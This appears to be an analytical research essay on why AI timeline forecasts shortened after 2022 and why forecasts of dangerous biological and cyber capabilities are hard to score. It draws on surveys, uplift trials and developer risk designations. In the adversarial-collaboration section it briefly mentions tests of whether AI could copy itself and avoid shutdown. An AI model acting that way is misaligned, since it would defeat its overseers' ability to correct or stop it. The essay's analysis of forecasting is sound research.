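| Surprise at released models | Soon after people encounter the models, and mostly among those who hadn't expected them | Particular models, and how much better they were than expected |
| Trends in computing power and algorithms | Gradually, or after new measurements of the trends | Growth rates and scaling laws |
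| Tests in biology and cyber operations | After results, in estimates of danger rather than of general AI, with poor results making dates later | Scores and trials |
| A change in who was asked | Only where the sample changed | None, since nobody has changed their mind |
| Public attention and imitation | After publicity, or after respected people moved | Other people's forecasts |
| Interests of developers and officials | Around laws, budgets and launches, among people with something to gain | Technical reasons, whatever the motive |

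### What a year without news should do

A forecast should change as time passes, even if nothing surprising happens. Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year. A median of 2060 seen from 2022 is 38 years away, so if *p* is the yearly chance, (1 − *p*)^38 = 0.5 and *p* is about 1.8%. If a year then passes without HLMI and nobody learns anything else, the chance in each remaining year is still 1.8%. The median is therefore still 38 years away, so it moves to 2061. A researcher who gave 2060 again would have become slightly more optimistic about progress.

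The same calculation for all four surveys gives these figures:

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Years away | Implied yearly chance | Median at the next survey if there were no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% | 2067 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1.8% | 2061 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2.8% | 2048 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 3.8% | |

The 2023 median was 14 years earlier than the no-news date, and the implied yearly chance had risen by more than half. The 2022 median was also earlier than its no-news date, by seven years, although it had moved only one year on the calendar. So researchers were probably already becoming more optimistic about the pace of progress before ChatGPT, by roughly one year per year.

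A constant yearly chance is only an illustration, because AI Impacts fitted gamma curves, in which the yearly chance can rise or fall. Someone who thinks HLMI needs about 40 more years of work gives it almost no chance at first and a higher one later, so a year without HLMI should barely change their median date, whereas someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for a long time should move theirs later by more than a year. But a constant chance fits the early part of the combined forecasts quite well. It would put the 10% date about six years after the 2022 survey and four years after the 2023 one, compared with seven and four in the combined forecasts.

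### Released models and the trends behind them

The timing of the 2023 jump is consistent with surprise at new models, and some people gave that as their reason. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told senators that the methods behind the new systems were not revolutionary, but that the gain from combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power was unexpected. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, most researchers asked about their own area of AI said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first.

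Metaculus users seem to have been surprised earlier, at least in part. Before ChatGPT came out, an XPT team quoted by Hadshar wrote that the Metaculus date for general AI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", and named GPT-3, Google's language model LaMDA and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion among the reasons. This makes sense if each group revised its forecasts when it first paid attention to the new models, rather than when the technology became possible.

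The cause of the revisions is hard to identify. GPT-3 had been public since 2020, so a researcher answering a survey in the summer of 2022 already had much of the evidence. Using a chatbot may have taught people something they couldn't learn from papers, or the publicity may have made them think about the question for the first time.

Trends in computing power would have changed estimates more gradually. They can explain some of the drift between 2016 and 2022, but not why the median moved so much further in the following 14 months. Still, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs, respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most. However, suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

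Forecasters could also know the trends without basing their dates on them. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses growth in spending, improvements in algorithms and other inputs to estimate when AI will become transformative. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports the model's results with inputs from the tournament's participants, whose forecasts for spending and algorithms differed greatly from the historical trends. The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. Asked directly, the same groups gave 3.75% and 16%. Part of this gap comes from definitions, because the direct question required economic output to jump by more than 15%. But the participants evidently did not get their dates by extrapolating computing power.

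Even someone who extrapolates the growth of computing power still has to judge how much is enough for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds the premises of Cotra's 2020 forecast "impressively correct" and its conclusion twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so that verdict compares her date with what people now expect and may be premature. If it is right, her error was not mainly about how fast computing power would grow.

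### Who was asked, and the XPT follow-up survey

A change in the sample is the easiest explanation to reject. In the 2023 survey, authors from the two original conferences gave nearly the same date for HLMI as everyone else. All respondents had published in 2022, so the survey had not picked up people who joined the field because of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and reports that all of them had shortened their estimates, which a new sample in one survey could not have caused.

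The XPT's follow-up survey shows how misleading a changing sample can be. The tournament's organisers ran it from November 2022 to February 2023, so it offers a rare chance to compare forecasts made before and after ChatGPT's release. Only one of its questions about the arrival of powerful AI had also appeared in the tournament. That question was about economic growth of more than 15% in a year by 2100, which many forecasters would expect only with very powerful AI.

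| Group | Tournament, to October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' median barely moved and the experts' medians fell, though they should have risen if ChatGPT had immediately convinced these people that powerful AI was close. But the tournament figures include only those follow-up respondents who had answered the same question earlier. Only five of them were AI experts, so the AI experts' tournament median is one person's answer. Another 18 joined them in the follow-up, and their answers could have produced the whole fall in that median without anyone changing their mind.

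The comparison has other limits. Some people may have answered before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, and everyone answered before GPT-4. The follow-up did not reward accuracy or include discussion with other forecasters. The question is also not very sensitive to dates, because someone who moved their estimate for advanced AI from 2060 to 2047 might give almost the same probability for an event before 2100.

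Differences in question wording also affected the estimates more than anything that happened that winter. Hadshar reports that in the follow-up, about 36% of experts gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while about 61% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%.

The organisers also asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide money among different risks. The answers showed no large shift towards AI. AI received the largest share in every case but one: in the follow-up, superforecasters dividing an imaginary $50 billion gave the most to nuclear weapons. The XPT therefore shows no sign of an immediate ChatGPT effect, but it could easily have missed one.

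### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The biology and cyber tests can't have caused much of the change in general timelines. AI Impacts had finished its 2023 survey before RAND and OpenAI published the first controlled comparisons in biology, and most of the respondents' work was unrelated to pathogens.

Test results fit the estimates of danger much better. Amodei gave his date after Anthropic's six-month study, and OpenAI raised its biology risk rating when o1 scored higher. But if tests drove these estimates, weak results should have moved them the other way. Amodei's dates for ASL-3 hardly changed after the trials of January 2024 found no significant uplift. He could reasonably reply that those trials used older models, and that he had based his date partly on extrapolation.

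The laboratory trial of 2025 had a clearer effect. After Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned its result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell slightly. Unlike the other comparisons, this one tracks the same people over a short interval, before and after a known piece of news. The trial came too late to explain any revision before 2025, but the response to it shows that at least some forecasters lower their estimates in response to tests as well as raise them.

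Demonstrations of dangerous abilities may not change people's estimates by much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The groups expected the answer to narrow a typical disagreement about the probability of existential catastrophe only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

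### Public attention and imitation

Some forecasters openly relied on other people's forecasts. One XPT team argued that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to people such as Cotra and to the Metaculus forecast. In August 2022, Cotra noted that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and in parts of the machine-learning community.

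Following other people isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may know something. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both the worried group and the sceptics would find it highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. People might follow their peers to fit in, or because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the second reason more likely but couldn't separate the two.

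Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but not to expect worse outcomes or faster technological progress after it. The mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI stayed at 20%. General panic over the publicity of 2023 should have changed these estimates too, so the results count against it, though not against researchers copying other people's dates.

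Attention to the risk could even make people less worried about it. During the project run by Rosenberg and colleagues, which began soon after GPT-4's release, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were now taking the risk more seriously. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A release can therefore shorten someone's timeline while lowering their estimate of the risk, which is one reason not to use either as a measure of the other.

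### The interests of developers and officials

Self-interest can't easily explain why the median estimate in the AI Impacts results moved by 13 years. Respondents' payment did not depend on their answers, and no individual could expect to influence policy through one answer among thousands.

Motive could have affected the dated warnings more. Amodei presented his forecast along with a request for compulsory testing. At the same hearing Bengio, who was not selling a chatbot, said that human-level AI within five years would be especially worrying because governments would probably need longer to prepare. He asked for faster regulation and much more spending on research. Someone who sincerely expected danger soon would ask for the same things at the same time, so we can infer almost nothing about motive from the timing. A private forecast written before the hearing would be more useful evidence.

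In January 2024, the NCSC probably underestimated how much AI would help with lateral movement, so it isn't a good example of the exaggeration one might expect from officials.

### Whether the revisions were predictable

The AI Impacts median estimate moved earlier in three consecutive surveys. If researchers could have predicted the later shifts, they should have included them in their earlier estimates.

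Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will have some dangerous capability by 2030, and expects an important test result next year that has a one-in-four chance of raising the forecast to 50%. To be consistent, the forecaster must expect the forecast to fall to 10% otherwise, because a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 10% is 20%. If the forecast could only rise to 50% or stay at 20%, its average next year would be 27.5%, and that should already be today's forecast.

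The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this to worry about AI. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 10%. Carlsmith had noticed many people becoming much more worried whenever a better model came out, even though anyone could have predicted that better models were coming.

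Carlsmith had done the same. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he used one. In April 2023 he read about an experiment that put 25 AI agents in a simulated village, and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. If asked a year earlier, he would have thought it very likely that researchers would run such an experiment. He concluded that his gut feelings had not reflected information he already had. One commenter on the essay agreed that something has gone wrong in such cases, but added that there may be no obvious change of belief to force on oneself.

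Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have a good defence. Consistency requires the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts to equal their current one, but the next move can still be more likely to go one way than the other. In the example above, the forecast falls three times out of four. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compares this to a sports match in which one side has a large but not unassailable lead. The leader's chance of winning usually rises slowly, but occasionally it collapses.

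Carlsmith accepts a version of this for AI. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by some date, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate of the risk is 4%. There is an 80% chance that this estimate will rise to 5% when AGI arrives, and otherwise it will fall to zero. So they will probably become slightly more worried.

The reply helps the surveyed researchers less than it first seems. With a roughly constant yearly chance, the median should usually move slightly later, with an occasional large move earlier, but theirs moved earlier every time. Three revisions are very few, though. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would be earlier one time in eight. The 10% date also moved four years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving two years earlier in 2023, so not every part of the forecast kept moving earlier. Every group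 in the 80,000 Hours review shortened its timelines, but all five were watching the same models, so they don't count as independent cases.

Forecasts that can now be checked have had mixed accuracy. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked experts' dates for particular AI milestones and found six too early and six too late. The XPT participants, by contrast, underestimated progress on all four AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of that group expected HLMI by 2030, so the group already expected fast progress.

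A permanent bias towards caution would have produced more consistent errors than these. More likely, the language models of 2022 and 2023 were better than most people had reason to expect, and some people were also slow to take in evidence they already had. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggests testing for slowness by checking whether a rise in a forecast one day makes another rise more likely the next. Metaculus has enough daily forecasts for this test, but AI Impacts has only four surveys, mostly of different people, which is too few.

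### Which causes the evidence can separate

There is enough evidence to set aside a changed sample, the biology and cyber tests, and the interests of AI companies as the main cause of the 2023 revision. Tests clearly affected the estimates of danger, but outsiders can't tell how much Amodei's date depended on test results, extrapolation or the wish for regulation, because Anthropic kept the details private.

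Nobody can separate the effect of surprise at the models from the effect of the attention they attracted. ChatGPT was evidence about what AI could do, and it also led millions of people, including many researchers, to begin talking about AI. The effect of growth in computing power is hard to separate too, since for most people a chatbot was the first visible result of it. To separate these causes, someone would have had to question the same researchers before and after each release, and to show some of them the new model and others only their colleagues' forecasts. Without such an experiment, the most plausible explanation is that researchers revised their estimates mostly because of what the models could do, and that publicity determined when they noticed.

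## Why the estimates are hard to score against later events

We can tell whether forecasters' new estimates were any better only by comparing them with what happened, not from the reasons for the revisions. For dangerous capabilities, that comparison is hard even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Who decides that the event has happened

A company can change a threshold while forecasts about it are still open. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, that asked whether OpenAI would report a model at High or above for CBRN risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) shows a forecast of 40% from nine people, while *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, another Metaculus page for the same question, shows 10%. OpenAI replaced its framework in April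 2025 and began tracking these risks differently, so the question would resolve as ambiguous, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, and we can't tell which forecast was better. Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, but under the new definition.

The rewrite also biased the results. OpenAI's models had already reached Medium for cyber operations and for autonomy under the old framework, so the questions about those levels resolved as yes. Cancelling the remaining questions partway through the year excluded events that would have happened later or not at all. Counting only the resolved questions therefore overstates how often the predicted events happened.

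Readers also tend to mistake a precautionary designation for a finding. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* attributes Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 to "improved capabilities in CBRN domains", although Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. It lists these protections beside OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI took because it couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A hurried reader could conclude that all three models had crossed a threshold.

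The date of a precautionary designation depends partly on how good the developer's tests are. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but only one can rule out the danger, because it has run a large laboratory trial with a reassuring result. The other has only a written test, on which its model already beats the experts. The company with the weaker evidence will designate its model first, and a forecaster who predicted an early date will be scored as correct.

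Developers usually make these judgments about their own models. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 threshold, rewrote it, ran the tests and decided how to treat Opus 4, after its chief executive had publicly forecast when the danger would arrive. The company might have been biased towards confirming his forecast, or against a designation that made the model more expensive to protect. Outsiders can't check for either bias without the private test results.

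Developers also choose how to present comparisons with people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results on a test of laboratory methods for work with human pathogens. All the models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human experts' reference score of 31%. But each expert had answered only a subset of the questions, tailored to their own field. The report discloses this, but a headline about models beating experts would probably leave it out.

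Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review those assumptions. One such assumption is that the testers have thought of every route to harm an attacker might find. Outside review would make the rulings more trustworthy, but the reviewers would still depend on the developer for access to the model and the results.

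### What a test result can date

Passing a test does not show that a model helps people do the work. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists on a test, yet novices who could use it that summer were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices who could not. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticizes hacking tests on similar grounds.

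Even direct measurements of uplift give conflicting results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial by Anthropic that gave an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Some of these models had made no detectable difference to task completion in Active Site's laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Someone could therefore cite one trial as evidence that uplift arrived in 2025, or another as evidence that it has not yet arrived.

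Poor hands-on technique was only part of the problem in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks of the participants who had used AI. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which needs only a computer, and then assembling them. Active Site had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many of them had requested several pieces, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given bad advice on choosing the DNA, where one would expect them to be most useful.

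Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Project Naptime later gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. The ability could be dated from the model's release, which would mean the first testers were wrong, or from the later demonstration, even though the model had not changed.

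Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. A finding that models lack a capability is therefore always provisional, and the accepted date for when they gained it can move earlier as testers get better.

Publication adds to the delay. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but SecureBio did not publish the comparison showing that it matched the median virologist until April 2025. A forecast of November 2024 for that event was six months too late if scored by the release date and five months too early by the publication date.

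### What the forecast assumed about safeguards

Amodei's written forecast applied only if appropriate guardrails were lacking. By July 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had guardrails for biology, so on a strict reading the forecast should be void. But those guardrails didn't cover open-source models, so anyone scoring the forecast would have to decide afterwards what "appropriate" had meant.

The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his spoken version, which had no such condition, so only the conditional forecast can be void. Active Site partly avoided the problem by giving its participants models without the usual filters. This recreated the missing condition, but that is only possible in an experiment, not with evidence from the outside world.

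A warning can also prevent the event it predicts and then look like a false alarm. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had added safeguards "after discovering this risk", so the company was acting on the forecast before the senators heard it. If nobody carries out a biological attack with a chatbot's help, that would not by itself show whether the safeguards worked, the models weren't good enough, or nobody capable tried.

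Warnings can also make a forecast come true. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 only because it had defined ASL-3 in 2023, partly in response to the danger Amodei described. This matters most if someone counts a designation such as ASL-3 as confirmation of a forecast. Forecasts of what a model knows are least affected, because a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, but a warning that slowed AI development would affect those forecasts too.

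### Rare harms and remembered hits

Righetti estimated the annual chance of an epidemic from an attack by one person or a tiny group. His estimates show that a period without such an epidemic would prove little. The table uses his estimate without the AI abilities he considered, his estimate with them, and the top of his range for the estimate with them.

| Annual chance of an epidemic | Three years without one | Ten years without one |
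|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 1.0% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| 13% | 65.9% | 24.8% |

Three quiet years are only slightly more likely at 0.15% than at 1.0%, so they give almost no reason to prefer the lower figure. It would take about 81 quiet years to double the odds in its favour. Even at 13%, three quiet years would be more likely than not. Yet the two main estimates imply very different numbers of deaths. Righetti puts expected deaths at about 2,000 a year without the AI capabilities and 14,000 with them. These are averages over many possible years, and in nearly all of those years such attacks would kill nobody.

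Righetti also cites the 2005 Lugar survey, in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Five years without such an attack would not have refuted them, because they had considered that outcome equally likely.

Some of the many forecasts in circulation will come true by luck, and people tend to remember those. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with roughly ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. A separate page, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, covers only its best calls, including one that the report had graded as partly right. A reader who saw only that page would greatly overestimate the forecasters' 48% hit rate. The report deserves credit for publishing its full record, which most people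 who warned about biology or cyber operations have never done.

The same selection can happen within one document. In his written testimony, Amodei also said that AI might produce extraordinary insights across much of science and engineering within two to three years, and he raised the possibility of large-scale misuse in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology. An admirer can now cite the espionage campaign of 2025 in support of the cybersecurity warning, while a critic can question the warning about nuclear technology.

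### Grading Amodei's forecast

Amodei forecast a substantial risk that, between July 2025 and July 2026, AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack. Three reasonable ways of grading this forecast give different results.

| Way of grading | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer designation | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. Both acted as a precaution. | Came true, at the start of the period or slightly before |
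| Virology test | o3 had matched the best of five expert teams by April 2025. | Came true about three months early |
| Laboratory trial | Between June and August 2025, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without. | Had not come true when the period began; no published trial shows whether it had by the end |

The designations fit his words better than they might seem to, because he predicted a "substantial risk" that models would have the ability, and a company that can't rule out the ability is saying something similar. But using them to score his prediction means relying on Anthropic's judgment, and he is its chief executive.

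One advantage of the virology test is that an outside organisation, SecureBio, ran it. But the test covers only part of Amodei's claim, which was about *all* the missing pieces, and troubleshooting virology experiments is only one of them.

The laboratory trial comes closest to testing his worry that AI "could greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out an attack. Its weakness is that Active Site finished it in August 2025, eleven months before the period ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. A repeat in July 2026 might have had a different result, although most of the forecasters who had seen the first result expected only a small improvement.

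Supporters of Amodei's forecast can accurately cite the designations, and sceptics can accurately cite the trial, because he didn't name a test in 2023 that would have settled the matter. He also gave no probability, so nobody could calculate a score even if everyone agreed on whether the forecast came true. The absence of an attack doesn't count against him, because he forecast only the ability to carry one out.

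### Scoring the British judgement on hacking

In October 2023, the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On its yardstick, "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%.

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happened and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it didn't. Because the word used in the forecast covers a range of about 25% to 35%, the score would be 0.42 to 0.56 if hacking had become fully automated and 0.06 to 0.12 if it hadn't.

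Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates and says 10% has an expected score of 0.25.

Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide what "fully automate" meant and when the forecast fell due. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, and elsewhere the assessment gives the period as "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The table uses 30% and public evidence.

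| Meaning of "fully automate" | Due at the end of 2024 | Due in April 2025 | Due at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known flaw from its description, without human help | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Do most of the hands-on work of a real break-in | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Complete a long attack on an undefended practice network | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Carry out a whole attack on a defended target with no human help | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

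A GPT-4 agent met the first meaning in April 2024, but the government can't have had such a weak standard in mind. The 2025 espionage campaign, as Anthropic describes it, meets the second, although an AI system that does 80–90% of the work has not *fully* automated it. AISI reported the first completion of its 32-step practice attack in April 2026, too late for any of these deadlines. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* reports that, according to the second International AI Safety Report, AI systems still could not conduct attacks entirely on their own. The most natural reading therefore gives a score of 0.09, which is good.

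### One score and calibration

Even if everyone agreed on a score of 0.09, it would be weak evidence of how good the government's analysts are. A forecaster who had said 5% would have scored better, at 0.0025, but may have been overconfident and lucky. If hacking had become fully automated, the 30% forecast would have scored 0.49, but it could still have been right, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten.

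It takes many forecasts to check whether an analyst is well calibrated, meaning that the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose an analyst gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each. If the analyst is well calibrated, there is still about a 15% chance that five or more of the events will happen. If such events actually happen half the time, there is about a 17% chance that three or fewer will happen. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to tell a good analyst from a bad one, and doing so reliably would take about a hundred.

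The 2023 assessment contains other scorable judgements. For example, the government thought it unlikely that progress in AI would slow, and highly unlikely (10–20%) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. But, as with the XPT's questions about AI, one mistake about the general pace of progress could make several of these judgements wrong.

A rough statistical correction for this treats *n* forecasts as about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants had underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks. If *r* was 0.7, those four forecasts would count as about 1.3 independent ones. If *r* was 0.5, even a hundred forecasts would count as only about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high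 for questions about language models over the same few years.

### Remedies in use by 2026

The simplest remedy is to fix the criteria in advance. AI Digest did this for its 2025 survey, and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. AI Futures Project invites people to repeat the exercise in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Participants can also check all their predictions instead of only their favourites. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

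OpenAI changed its risk levels even where forecasting questions had fixed criteria. Organisers who need fixed criteria are also tempted to ask about whatever is easy to measure, and nobody knows how much danger a given SWE-bench score implies. Even with fixed criteria, respondents may answer with different information. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%, so people who answered in January had an easier task than those who answered in early December.

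It may be unclear what a forecast predicted, even when the later measurement is clear. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks a scenario published in April 2025 against METR's estimates of how long a coding task AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the project's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph it had shared, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph would say the forecast was too fast, while the project can say its model was about right.

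For one question, the XPT's organisers specified a judge instead of a definition of AGI. The question resolves according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This approach avoids an argument over definitions in 2030, but it requires people to forecast one man's opinion.

Another remedy is to question the same people repeatedly, so that a change in the results can't come from a change in the sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, a panel would have shown which researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT. But panel members can drop out, and those who stay may become unlike other experts as they get used to forecasting.

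A panel doesn't protect against badly worded questions or misleading summaries either. The institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that presenting the answers as probabilities makes the wording of the question especially important. Critics then pointed out that the panel's members had predicted how others would judge which scenario best matched events, and had not given probabilities. Similarly, a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording of its report.

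The most informative remedy so far has been to collect forecasts of a trial's result before anyone knows it. Parry and colleagues did this for Active Site's laboratory trial, for which Hong and colleagues had registered the main measure in advance. The result was clearly defined and due in a few months, and nobody could claim afterwards to have expected it all along.

Parry and colleagues scored forecasts on 12 questions and picked out the 15 most accurate people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. But all the forecasts concerned one trial with one generation of models, so they are correlated, as forecasts on other AI questions are. After everyone had seen the result and one another's forecasts, estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 moved closer together. People may have learned something, or they may simply have moved towards the group.

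Predicting a trial well also doesn't show that someone can predict an attack. Before they learned the trial's result, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median risk of 0.18% for an outbreak of this kind, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, as both groups expect, the two estimates will have almost identical Brier scores.
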